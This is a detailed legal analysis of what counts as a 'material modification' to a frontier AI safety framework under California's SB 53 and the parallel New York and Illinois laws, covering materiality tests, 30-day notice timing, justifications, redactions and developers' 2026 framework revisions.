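A large frontier developer has to publish and justify a change to its framework only if the change is a "material modification". California's SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not this one. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a law firm's guide, pointed out the missing definition three days after the governor signed the law. New York and Illinois then copied the phrase without defining it.

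California has no routine process for defining "material modification". The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists only three terms for that review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

A change could plausibly count as material under at least four tests. It could count if a reasonable reader would think it important, if it touches one of the ten topics a framework must cover, if it alters catastrophic risk or the safeguards against it, or if it meets the developer's own definition. A regulator could also define the term by listing the edits that don't count.

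### Similar phrases in SB 53

SB 53 also uses "material modifications" to describe changes to models. The computing that counts toward the law's threshold includes computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Courts often assume that a phrase has the same meaning throughout a law. If it does here, the bar for a material modification is fairly low, because developers fine-tune models all the time. This is weak evidence, though, because training a model further has little in common with editing a document.

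A "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, but the test for substantial modification differs from the test for a material change to a framework. "Substantial" suggests a large change and "material" an important one, so a one-word edit to a framework can be material without being substantial. Developers must explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified, but not how they decide that a framework change is material.

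SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption does not extend to the change-notice rule, so a developer that honestly but wrongly treats a change as immaterial still breaks the rule. If a developer publishes a serious weakening of its framework on time but describes it as minor, the description could violate the ban.

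### Importance to a reasonable reader

American courts have spent decades working out what "material" means in securities law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. Their joint statement disclosed the 34% stake and that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. It left out that National's president chaired TSC's board. A shareholder sued over this and several other omissions.

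The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low because it worried that companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder must have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed their vote.

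In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same standard to securities fraud more broadly. It added that the materiality of an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, depends on both the event's probability and its size. This test suits catastrophic risk well, because a small change in the chance of a very large disaster can be important.

Under this test, adapted to SB 53, a change would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would consider it important in judging how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A California court would probably start with this test because lawyers already know it. The Supreme Court also thought courts should resolve doubts in favor of the people a disclosure rule protects, partly because management controls what the document contains. Developers likewise control what their frameworks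 contain.

It is hard to decide who the reasonable reader is. Unlike a shareholder with a vote to cast, someone reading a framework usually has no particular decision to make. The California legislature wanted to inform "the government and the public", and the public includes both biosecurity experts and people who have never heard of a safety framework. Anthropic's May 2025 change to a footnote about insiders would have meant a lot to a security specialist but little to most people. The specialist seems the better choice, since most people will learn about changes from specialists who read these documents.

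Developers could also use the idea of a total mix as an excuse. In the TSC case, the Court declined to rule that the missing facts about National's control were automatically material, because the companies had already disclosed so much about it. A developer that had mentioned a change in a blog post could similarly argue that a change notice would add nothing. This argument should fail under SB 53, because a developer that makes a material modification must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change, and a blog post that mentions the change doesn't replace them.

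### Changes to the ten required topics

A simpler test would treat any change to the framework's content on one of the ten required topics as material. The legislature chose those topics, so it presumably thought them important. A compliance officer could also apply the test in minutes, without imagining a reader or estimating a risk. The test would cover procedural changes that look harmless on their own, such as letting an executive instead of the board approve future amendments, because internal governance is one of the topics.

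If every change to the text on a required topic were material, almost every edit would qualify, because the ten topics cover nearly everything in a framework. Even rewording a sentence about cybersecurity without changing its meaning would count. The word "material" would then have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant.

The test could also miss important changes. Suppose a developer narrows its definition of the models the framework covers. The new definition might not fall under any of the ten topics, even though it affects the framework's promises on all of them. The list is therefore more useful for finding changes to examine more closely than for deciding whether they are material.

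### Changes to the risk or the safeguards

A third test is based on a framework's purpose of managing catastrophic risk. Under this test, a change is material if it could alter either that risk or the safeguards the developer has committed to.

Whether a change counts as material can depend on whether it is judged by its effect on risk or on safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 footnote reduced the security that the company had promised. But if Anthropic was right that theft adds little to the risk from amateur weapon-makers, the footnote barely affected that risk.

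Outsiders would struggle to apply the part of the test about risk because the developer has most of the evidence. The developer's own staff are unlikely to conclude that a change they want makes a catastrophe more likely. The word "could" is also too broad, like the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected in the TSC case, because almost any change could conceivably affect the risk of a catastrophe. But if the test required proof that a change *would* increase the risk, developers would nearly always win.

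The part about safeguards is much easier to apply. A reader can compare the old and new texts and check whether the developer still has to do everything it had to do before. Securities regulation has a similar rule in *Form 8-K*, the report American public companies use to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors about important events. Item 3.03 of the form is titled "Material Modification to Rights of Security Holders", which is almost the same wording as SB 53. If a company materially modifies the documents that define investors' rights, it must report the date and general effect of the change. The duty depends on a change to the rights, so nobody has to show that investors will lose money.

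A materiality test based on safeguards could still miss changes that make a developer less accountable. If a company drops a promise to publish its test results, its models may be as safe as before, but outsiders can no longer check. To cover such changes, the definition of safeguards would need to include commitments to test, report and seek approval, as well as technical measures such as filters.

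### The developer's own definition

A developer could also write its own definition of a material modification. The framework's required passage on updates would be a natural place to list the changes the developer considers material. A definition written for one framework can be more precise than a general rule. For example, the developer could promise a change notice whenever it alters a danger threshold, a required test or the list of people who can approve a release, and it would then have to keep that promise.

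A developer could define "material" to suit itself, for example by counting only changes that "significantly reduce" its safeguards and then finding that none of its changes are significant. But SB 53 gives developers no power to define the law's terms, so a court should let a developer's definition widen the duty to publish but not narrow it.

The SEC made a similar distinction in its 2003 rule on corporate codes of ethics. It left the provisions of each code to the company, explaining that codes "do, and should, vary from company to company", but it decided itself which amendments a company has to disclose.

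### Exempting trivial edits

That rule, now Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, is probably the closest existing model for SB 53. It also concerns a document that a company writes to govern its own conduct and then has to make public. Congress had ordered the SEC to require immediate disclosure of any change to a company's code of ethics for its senior financial officers. The SEC extended the rule to chief executives and then limited it in three ways:

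- The amended provision must apply to the chief executive or a senior financial officer.
- It must relate to one of the elements in the SEC's definition of a code of ethics, such as honest conduct, accurate disclosure or prompt internal reporting of violations.
- The company does not have to disclose "technical, administrative or other non-substantive amendments".

The SEC gave the example of a code that covers both directors and executives. If the company amends a provision that affects only directors, it does not have to report the change. The SEC wanted companies to be able to keep broad codes without reporting every amendment. A company that must report a change has four business days to do so and can report it on its website.

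Under this approach, SB 53 would treat every change to a framework's catastrophic risk protocols as material unless the change was technical, administrative or otherwise non-substantive. This would shift the burden from critics, who must justify demanding notice under the reasonable-reader test, to developers, who would have to justify not giving it. The Supreme Court's worry about an avalanche of trivial information has less force here because even the companies that revise their frameworks most often have published only a few versions a year.

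The SEC's approach may be broader than SB 53's wording allows, because Congress's rule covered "any change" and the SEC excluded the trivial ones, whereas California's covers "material" changes. A developer could reasonably argue that some changes have substance but are still too small to be material. For example, cutting outside testers' time with a model from 30 days to 29 changes a safeguard, but few people would call the change important.

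Companies can also describe almost any edit as a clarification. In its 2025 change log, for instance, OpenAI mentioned only "more detail" where it had narrowed its promise on fine-tuned models. An exemption for non-substantive edits would have to depend on whether the edit changes the developer's obligations, not on how the developer describes it.

Item 5.05 also covers waivers. A company must report when it approves a "material departure" from its code for one of these officers, or when an executive learns of such a departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer that wants to depart from its framework has to amend it first. The developer has to explain the amendment only if it is a material modification.

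### Eight hard cases

The table below applies these tests to eight changes. For the developer's own definition, it uses a narrow example that covers only changes that "significantly reduce the safeguards we apply to our models". The last column uses the SEC's approach. "Yes" means the change is material and the developer must issue a change notice.

| Change | Reasonable reader | Ten topics | Risk or safeguards | Developer's narrow definition | Everything except non-substantive edits |
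|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected typo | No | Yes, if the passage covers a required topic | No | No | No |
| A threshold with a new name and the same meaning | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A security rule that covers fewer people | Yes | Yes | Yes for safeguards, arguable for risk | Arguable | Yes |
| "Will" changed to "may" | Yes | Yes | Yes for safeguards | No, if practice stays the same | Yes |
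| A commitment moved to a linked document | Yes, if that document is outside the framework | Yes | Yes, if that document is outside the framework | No | Yes, if that document is outside the framework |
| A stricter safeguard | Yes, if the difference is significant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new exception for competitors' conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, until the developer uses it | Yes |
| Ten small edits that together weaken a rule | Yes, if a court counts them together | Yes, for each edit | Yes for safeguards | No, if the developer judges each edit separately | Yes, for each edit with substance |

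The typo and the renamed threshold are easy to classify under every test except the one based on topics, which is a good reason not to use that test alone. But if a developer describes a change in a threshold from 5% to 50% as a correction, it should still publish a change notice, even if the old figure was a mistake, because the new figure changes when its safeguards apply.

A change like Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which narrowed a security standard, would almost certainly be material in a legally required framework. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against theft by "internal or external parties", and a security specialist would want to know that a standard no longer covers many internal parties.

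Changing "will" to "may" can be a material modification even if the developer's practice stays the same. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts *will* test every new model, and the developer changes this to *may*. The developer can then stop the testing at any time without violating its framework or editing it again, so this edit is the last event that could trigger a change notice. That is true even if the developer keeps testing as before and claims that nothing has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 developers, found that discretionary language of this kind limits what regulators can verify.

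**A commitment moved to a linked document.** A developer might move its list of biological tests from the framework to a linked technical guide without changing a word of the list. The move is administrative if the guide is still part of the framework. If it isn't, SB 53 no longer requires the developer to follow the list, and the developer can later shorten it without a change notice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that leaving details for later limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materializes. Item 3.03 of Form 8-K addresses a similar maneuver by requiring a company to report a material limit on investors' rights even when the limit comes from issuing or modifying a different class of securities. A developer could avoid the problem by stating in its framework that the guide is part of it.

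The word "modification" covers changes that strengthen safeguards as well as those that weaken them, so a significant tightening is material on the most natural reading. This matters because revisions often tighten one rule and loosen another, and people can disagree about which effect is larger. If only weakenings counted, a developer could decide that a mixed revision was an improvement on balance and publish no justification. Companies are usually happy to announce improvements, and an attorney general is unlikely to sue over one that goes unannounced.

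**A new exception for competitors' conduct.** Suppose a developer adds a sentence allowing it to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without that safeguard. On the day of the edit, all of its models are as well protected as before. Under the reasoning in *Basic v. Levinson*, an unlikely event can still be material if its effects would be large enough, so the edit could be material even if the developer argues that the exception may never matter. In a competitive industry, the event may not even be unlikely. If the developer later uses the exception, it won't need to change the framework, so it won't owe a change notice then.

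### Small edits that add up

A series of small edits is the hardest case, because a developer can make each one in good faith. A framework might promise that two outside teams will test each new model for four weeks with full access, and that the board will read their reports before release. In February the developer limits the promise to "major" new models. In April it reduces four weeks to three, because the last round of tests finished early. In May it changes "full access" to "appropriate access". By December, after several more edits, one team tests some models for a week and sends a summary to a vice president. No single edit seemed worth announcing, but any reader who compared the January and December versions would see that most of the safeguard was gone.

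Under SB 53, it is more sensible to judge edits to a framework together than one at a time. The developer would compare its current framework with the last version it published and justified under the rule, or with its first framework if it has never published a change notice. Once the total difference becomes material, the developer would owe a notice covering all the edits since that version. A developer could argue that the phrase "a material modification" in SB 53 means a single edit, but that reading would let developers avoid giving notice of any large change by dividing it into small ones.

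Securities regulation already counts cumulatively. Under Item 3.02 of Form 8-K, most companies don't have to report an unregistered sale of shares if their sales since the last report add up to less than 1% of the shares outstanding. Small sales can therefore trigger a report together even if each one is below the limit. In the TSC case, the Supreme Court also considered some of the omissions "separately or together", though it reached the same conclusion either way.

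The idea of a running total would work for a framework, but a percentage would not, because a single word may matter more than a page of background. Keeping a running total requires the developer to save a dated copy of each version and compare every new draft with both the previous version and the last one it justified, as lawyers routinely do with contracts.

Adopting the SEC's exemption for non-substantive edits would greatly reduce the problem. The developer would owe a notice for each substantive edit, so nothing important could build up between notices. There would be more notices, some of them about changes that few people care about. A developer could reduce the number by combining its edits into one revision, which would also be easier for readers to follow.

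### Who decides

The developer first decides whether a modification is material, and in most cases its decision will probably be final. Few companies have an internal check on that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 developers a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

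If a developer decides that a change is not material, the attorney general can disagree and sue, but only after learning of the change. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on the media, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

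Courts make the final decision, which may be hard to predict. In the TSC case, the Supreme Court described materiality as a mixed question of law and fact that usually belongs at trial. It said a judge should settle the question earlier only if an omission is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. One dispute was over how far National's offer for TSC's common stock exceeded the market price. The companies had mentioned a "substantial premium", and the prices in their statement implied 22%. The appeals court calculated about 2%, the companies defended 14%, and the Supreme Court left the question for trial. A dispute over whether "appropriate access" is materially worse than "full access" could easily be left for trial too.

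This uncertainty should encourage a cautious developer to publish, because a change notice takes only a few hours to write and a wrong guess can lead to a lawsuit. But the penalties are small for companies of this size, so a developer that expects bad publicity from a change, and thinks it can reasonably argue that the change is immaterial, may prefer to risk not publishing.

Official guidance would help both sides. In the TSC case, the Supreme Court noted that the SEC's view of materiality deserved consideration because the SEC had written the rule in question. California has no equivalent regulator for frameworks. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The proposals listed in the announcement do not include a definition of material modification,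 but baseline standards would make one easier to write, because the state could treat any change to how a developer meets a standard as material.

The same announcement mentions two recently signed California laws that could provide a second opinion on what is material. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An auditor could read each revision and record whether they agree with the developer about which changes were material, which would give the attorney general evidence instead of just suspicion.

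Expert proposals have so far focused on other parts of the law. The summary of the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early. It does not mention how to judge changes to frameworks, though the two subjects are closely connected.

A short, workable definition could treat a modification as material if it changes what the developer must do to assess, reduce or report catastrophic risk. All changes since the developer's last change notice would be considered together. The definition would exempt corrections, changes of form, and differences too slight to matter to an informed reader. California's legislature could add this definition to SB 53, and New York could probably adopt it by regulation. Until one of them acts, a developer could write it into its own framework.

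## Publishing and justifying a change within 30 days

A large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the whole modified document and a justification for the change. All three state laws require it to publish both "clearly and conspicuously", but none defines those words.

The justification alerts readers to a change. If a developer replaces the file on its website with a new version at the same address, the new framework is as easy to find as the old one, but returning readers have no reason to think anything is different. A developer can hardly justify a change without mentioning it, so these readers will learn of the change if the justification is displayed prominently, rather than only in a footnote deep in the document.

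The developer has to justify "that modification", which suggests that a revision with four material changes needs a reason for each. The California Legislature's instruction that courts construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes favors this reading, as does its finding that the public needed "timely and accurate information". A developer could still argue that the whole revision is one modification and that one general reason covers it.

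A developer can post a modified framework immediately and publish the justification later, up to 30 days after making the change. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, writes that the developer must post the modification "together with" its justification, but SB 53 joins the two only with "and".

### What the rule leaves out

None of the three statutes requires the developer to:

- announce a change before it takes effect;
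- publish a comparison that marks the changed passages;
- keep a changelog;
- keep earlier versions online;
- send the modified framework to the state.

The missing comparison does little harm on its own, because anyone with both versions can make one in minutes. But the developer may take down the old version on the day it posts the new one, and outsiders then depend on someone having saved a copy.

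New York considered a partial remedy. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, as the State Senate published it, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The public wouldn't have seen these documents, but an investigator could have used them to work out which rule applied on which day. The March 2026 amendments replaced that text, and the current law has no such requirement.

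New York could still require developers to file their frameworks. Section 1429 of the act, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* added, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider requiring "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". If the office required this for modified versions too, the state would have a dated copy of each version. The European Union's code of practice already requires a changelog and prompt filing with the regulator.

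### When the 30 days begin

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it. Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary of its yearly audit within 30 days "after receiving the audit report". Both provisions specify the event that starts the period, but the change-notice rule requires action "within 30 days" without specifying a starting event.

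The sentence begins "If a large frontier developer makes a material modification", so the 30 days presumably start when the developer makes the modification. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, seem to read it this way, since they write that a company must publish the new version within 30 days if it "alters" its framework. But a company usually changes a document in stages. Suppose its officers approve a new version on 1 March, its staff first make a decision under it on 20 March, and the company posts it with a justification on 15 April. The posting is within 30 days of the first decision but not of the approval.

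| Event that starts the clock | Date of the event | Deadline | Was the notice on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | 1 March | 31 March | No, 15 days late |
| First use | 20 March | 19 April | Yes |
| Posting | 15 April | 15 May | Yes |

Posting the new version is the least plausible starting point for the 30 days. If a developer never posted it, the period would never begin, so the rule would not apply to the silent edits it seems best suited to prevent. The requirement to publish the modified framework within 30 days would also be pointless, because the developer would already have published it when the period began.

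There is a stronger case for first use, because that is when a change begins to affect how the company handles a model. But first use is hard to identify. If a developer changes "will" to "may" in a promise about outside testing and then carries on testing, it is unclear when it first uses the new wording. That might be years later, when it first skips a test, and the public would not learn until then that the promise had been dropped.

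Internal approval fits the word "makes" best, and the company's minutes should record the date. But officers may approve a version in March that takes effect in June, so the most sensible starting point for the 30 days is the day staff must start following the new text. This will usually be the day of approval.

Under any of these readings, outsiders can't check whether a developer met the deadline unless the developer discloses the date of the change. They might see, for example, that a notice appeared on 15 April, but not whether the officers approved the change in March or the previous November. Including the approval date in the notice would solve this, but the statutes don't require it.

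### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to filter every answer its most capable models give about dangerous pathogens, whoever the customer is. The developer then exempts business customers and releases a new model.

| Day | What the developer does | What its published framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approves a version that exempts business customers, effective at once | A filter for every customer |
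| 5 | Deploys a new model without the filter for business customers | A filter for every customer |
| 30 | Publishes the modified framework and a justification | A filter for everyone except business customers |

The change notice is on time even if the 30 days start at internal approval. But for 25 days, the public framework describes a safeguard that the new model doesn't have for some of its users. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on which version of the framework it had to follow on day 5.

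The developer can reasonably argue that the new version takes effect before it is published. SB 53's definition of a framework doesn't mention publication. The change-notice rule also refers to a "modified frontier AI framework" that the developer has yet to publish, so a modified framework can exist before publication. The developer might add that the legislature would have had no reason to allow 30 days for publishing a framework that had no force until then.

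The argument for the old version starts with the main duty to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. All four verbs have the same object, so the developer must follow the same framework that it must publish. On day 5, it had published only the old one. If an unpublished version could replace the old one, a developer could spend a month complying with a document that no outsider could read, while the public relied on one that no longer applied.

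The 30 days are still useful if the old version applies until the developer publishes the new one. A developer that tightens a safeguard can usually start at once, because the stricter practice also satisfies the old version, and then has a month to write up the change. A developer that wants to loosen a safeguard would have to publish the change first, but it could do so without waiting the full 30 days.

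The old version therefore seems to have applied on day 5, which would make the deployment a violation even though the developer gave notice on time, on day 30. But the text is unclear, and a court might hesitate to penalize a developer that had read it the other way. A cautious developer would publish the new framework before deploying the model.

The developer must also publish a transparency report on the new model by day 5. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for that model.

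If the developer describes the filter and its exemption, a careful reader can compare the report with the published framework and discover the change 25 days early. If the developer instead says it applied every safeguard in its framework, readers will assume it means the published one, and the statement could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance.

The developer could also keep the report vague, writing that it had applied safeguards in proportion to the risk and leaving out the filter. The law requires a summary of the steps the developer took, so the developer doesn't clearly have to list one it didn't take. A reader would then have to notice that the report never mentions the filter.

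The developer might not have to publish a transparency report if it switched off the filter on a model it had already released. A report is due only for a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and a filter that runs separately from a model is arguably not part of it. The public might then not learn of the change until day 30.

### Amending before a breach

The example raises the possibility that a developer can avoid ever breaching its framework by changing it first. The argument runs as follows:

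1. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework.
2. It can change its framework at any time and for any reason.
3. A change takes effect as soon as the developer adopts it.
4. After that, conduct that only the old version ruled out complies with the framework.
5. The developer has 30 days to publish the change.
6. Therefore a developer that is about to breach its framework can amend it in private, go ahead, and publish the change later without violating anything.

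Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time, for any reason and without official approval, provided it follows the update process that the framework must describe. If the framework requires the board to approve every change, an executive who rewrites a passage alone has breached it. A developer could also commit itself to a waiting period, which it would then have to observe.

The amendment also has to come before the conduct. A developer that deploys the model on day 5 and approves the exemption on day 6 has already violated the old version, and nothing in SB 53 lets a later amendment excuse the violation. Outsiders would find it hard to establish the order because a change notice doesn't have to include the approval date. A developer that gave a false date to hide a breach would risk a second violation for misleading the public about its compliance.

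The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a change takes effect when the developer adopts it. The argument fails if the published framework applies until the developer replaces it, because a private amendment would then give no protection.

A weaker version of the argument does hold. The developer could publish the loosened framework and a short justification on the morning of day 5 and deploy the model that afternoon. It would then comply with the framework in force and would have given notice 25 days before the deadline. ARI objects that under SB 53 a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety.

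ARI is right about this, and it follows from letting developers write their own rules. But it matters whether the developer has to publish a change before it releases the model. If it does, employees, customers and journalists can read the weaker promise by the time the model comes out, and some may object loudly enough to change the company's mind. If it can make the change privately, they may not learn of it until people have been using the model for weeks.

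### What a justification must contain

The statutes require "a justification" and don't describe it further. Kilpatrick Townsend calls it a "brief" justification, but the statutes don't use that word. The table below gives three justifications that a developer might write for exempting business customers from the filter. The wording and figures are invented.

| Kind of justification | Example | What a reader can check |
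|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "We updated this section to reflect our current approach." | Nothing |
| Reason | "The filter was blocking vaccine researchers at our business customers." | Whether the reason makes sense and customers had complained |
| Reason with evidence about risk | "The filter blocked 6% of these customers' legitimate questions. In 200 attempts without it, outside testers got no useful help with a weapon." | Whether the tests were good enough to support the change |

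The bare assertion probably doesn't comply. Justifying a change means giving a reason for thinking it right or reasonable, and this sentence only confirms that the developer made the change. An attorney general could argue that the developer published no justification.

The plain reason probably complies, but it leaves out whether the exemption makes a catastrophe more likely, which is what a reader would most want to know. Even if the vaccine researchers had a real problem, the exemption may be a bad way to solve it. None of the three statutes requires the developer to discuss the effect on risk, provide evidence or explain what it will do instead.

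SB 53 also requires a "justification" for redactions, but that rule is more demanding. A developer that withholds part of a document has to show that this is necessary for one of a short list of purposes, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The law lists no acceptable purposes for changing a framework. A developer could write that a safeguard was expensive, or that a competitor had dropped it, and this would count as a justification even if most readers thought it was a poor one.

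SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how detailed the justification must be, which is consistent with the rest of the law. In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the framework and the transparency reports. It would be odd to hold the explanation of a change to a higher standard than the framework itself. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, but it doesn't apply that requirement to the justification.

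The ban on materially false or misleading statements does set a minimum standard for the justification. If the developer said it dropped the filter because of the vaccine researchers but did so to save money, its justification could mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could also mislead the public in this way if it amended its framework to avoid a breach but gave another reason.

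The ban also encourages developers to write less, because a bare assertion is harder for an attorney general to prove false than a justification with figures. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, one reader objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another, tlevin, replies that the law separately requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. This reply is weaker for justifications, because a developer can satisfy the duty to publish one in a single sentence. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure honest developers, but their lawyers may still prefer a shorter justification.

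A useful justification would quote the old and new promises, give the reason for the change, and present the evidence on how it affects risk. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the yearly review in an earlier version of the RAISE Act had to account for changes in models' capabilities and in industry best practices, so the reasons might cover these too. A developer that loosens a safeguard could explain which of the two had changed, or say that neither had.

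A developer that removes a safeguard should publish a summary of what it found about the consequences, or disclose that it didn't examine them. It has presumably examined them already, so the summary would take little extra work. Requiring evidence for every change would be excessive, though. A developer shouldn't need a study to justify adding a second outside tester, for example.

### Redacting a change

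A developer may redact any document it publishes to comply with these rules, including both parts of a change notice, but only as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has withheld and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

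Redaction can hide a change in the published framework. Suppose a framework limits how many employees can access the weights of unreleased models, and the developer redacts the number for security reasons. If the developer then raises the limit from 40 to 400, the public version will look the same.

Readers can learn of such a change only from the justification. The developer could reasonably redact both figures there too, but still say that it raised the limit and explain why. It would seldom need to withhold the whole justification, because attackers gain little from knowing that a limit rose by an unknown amount. A developer that published two identical-looking frameworks and a blacked-out justification would struggle to show that it had published the change "clearly and conspicuously".

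A developer could also redact a passage that used to be public. Because this changes what outsiders can read but not what its staff must do, the developer could argue that it hasn't modified the framework and doesn't have to give a change notice. It would still have to describe the redaction in the published version. Outsiders have reason to be wary of such a redaction, because they couldn't see later changes to the passage for themselves.

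Oddly, the five-year rule requires a developer to keep the old wording when it replaces a redacted passage, but lets it delete an old passage that was public. Outsiders who want a record of the public passages therefore have to save their own copies.

The Assembly committee notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request unredacted copies of developers' records. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would probably have to obtain them through an investigation or a lawsuit.

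Illinois will give this access to an independent auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the act, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. An auditor with both versions of the access limit would see the increase from 40 to 400 and could judge whether the public justification described it fairly. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, none of the three laws gives anyone outside the company a routine way to check a redacted change.

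## How developers have changed their frameworks since January 2026

Anthropic issued five new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026 and publicly described the changes in each. SB 53 may not have required it to explain any of them, because Anthropic treats that policy as voluntary and complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI now keeps two documents as well.

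The change-notice rule has therefore had few visible effects. Neither company is known to have materially modified the document it names as its legal framework. xAI and Google DeepMind replaced their frameworks, but it is unclear whether they published justifications.

### The changes on record

The table covers changes up to early December 2026. The last column shows the number of days between a change taking effect and the developer publishing it. "Not established" means the answer is unknown, so it shouldn't count against the developer.

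| Document | Role | Change in 2026 | Published reasons | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 framework | None found | None found | None to count |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Voluntary | 24 February: complete rewrite | Yes, at length | 0 |
| Version 3.1 | Voluntary | 2 April: redefined the threshold for automated research | Yes | 0 |
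| Version 3.2 | Voluntary | 29 April: gave a trust powers over outside review | No, only a description | 0 |
| Version 3.3 | Voluntary | 26 May: revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons | One phrase | 0 |
| Version 3.4 | Voluntary | 8 July: narrowed the research threshold and let fewer staff see full risk reports | Yes, for the main changes | 0, if Anthropic kept to its own rule |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 framework | 28 May: first version, with no later change found | Not needed for a first version | None to count |
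| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own policy | No new version found, but OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August | Yes, for the planned rewrite | None to count |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not established | April: version 3.1 | Not established | Not established |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Not established | No dated change found | None found | None to count |
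| xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Apparently its SB 53 framework | 30 June: dropped its triggers for updates and added safeguards | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic's zeros are counted from the dates its changes took effect. The numbers would be higher if counted from board approval, but Anthropic doesn't publish those dates.

The table covers less than one year of evidence from five developers and includes only changes they published. A developer that silently edited its framework would look the same as one that changed nothing. The table can show how companies handle changes they are willing to disclose, but it provides little evidence of how many other changes they made.

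xAI's revision is the likeliest case for a legally required notice, because it replaced the company's triggers for updates with a promise of periodic review. How a developer updates its framework is one of the ten topics SB 53 requires it to cover, and an informed reader would probably care about losing a firm trigger. If the change took effect on 30 June, xAI had until 30 July to publish its reasons.

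### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It is unclear which document the company relied on before then, though the Preparedness Framework seems the most likely. That framework was central to a dispute in February over whether OpenAI had broken the law. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied.

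If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, the company then replaced it entirely, which would be a material modification under any sensible test. OpenAI announced the new document the day it was published and explained that it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. This explanation gives a reason for the new document but doesn't identify which promises in the old one stopped being legally binding, if any ever were.

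The rules for future changes in OpenAI's new framework go further than the law requires. OpenAI promises to record material updates and their justifications in a changelog, publish them within 30 days, and present them to a safety committee of its foundation's board. SB 53 doesn't require a changelog or a presentation to a committee. But OpenAI doesn't define "material", and the 30 days run from "the update", which could mean when OpenAI approves a new version or when it posts it.

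OpenAI is not known to have needed to use these rules. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated service that tracks companies' terms and policies, lists a change in September but classifies it as formatting and editing that does not affect OpenAI's obligations. The service appears to track the web page about the framework, not the PDF that contains it, so it could miss a change to the framework.

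OpenAI has changed its practices much more than its documents. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new safeguards after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early signs that the company's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of systems that run code written by models, and extended automated monitoring to more of its training runs. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors.

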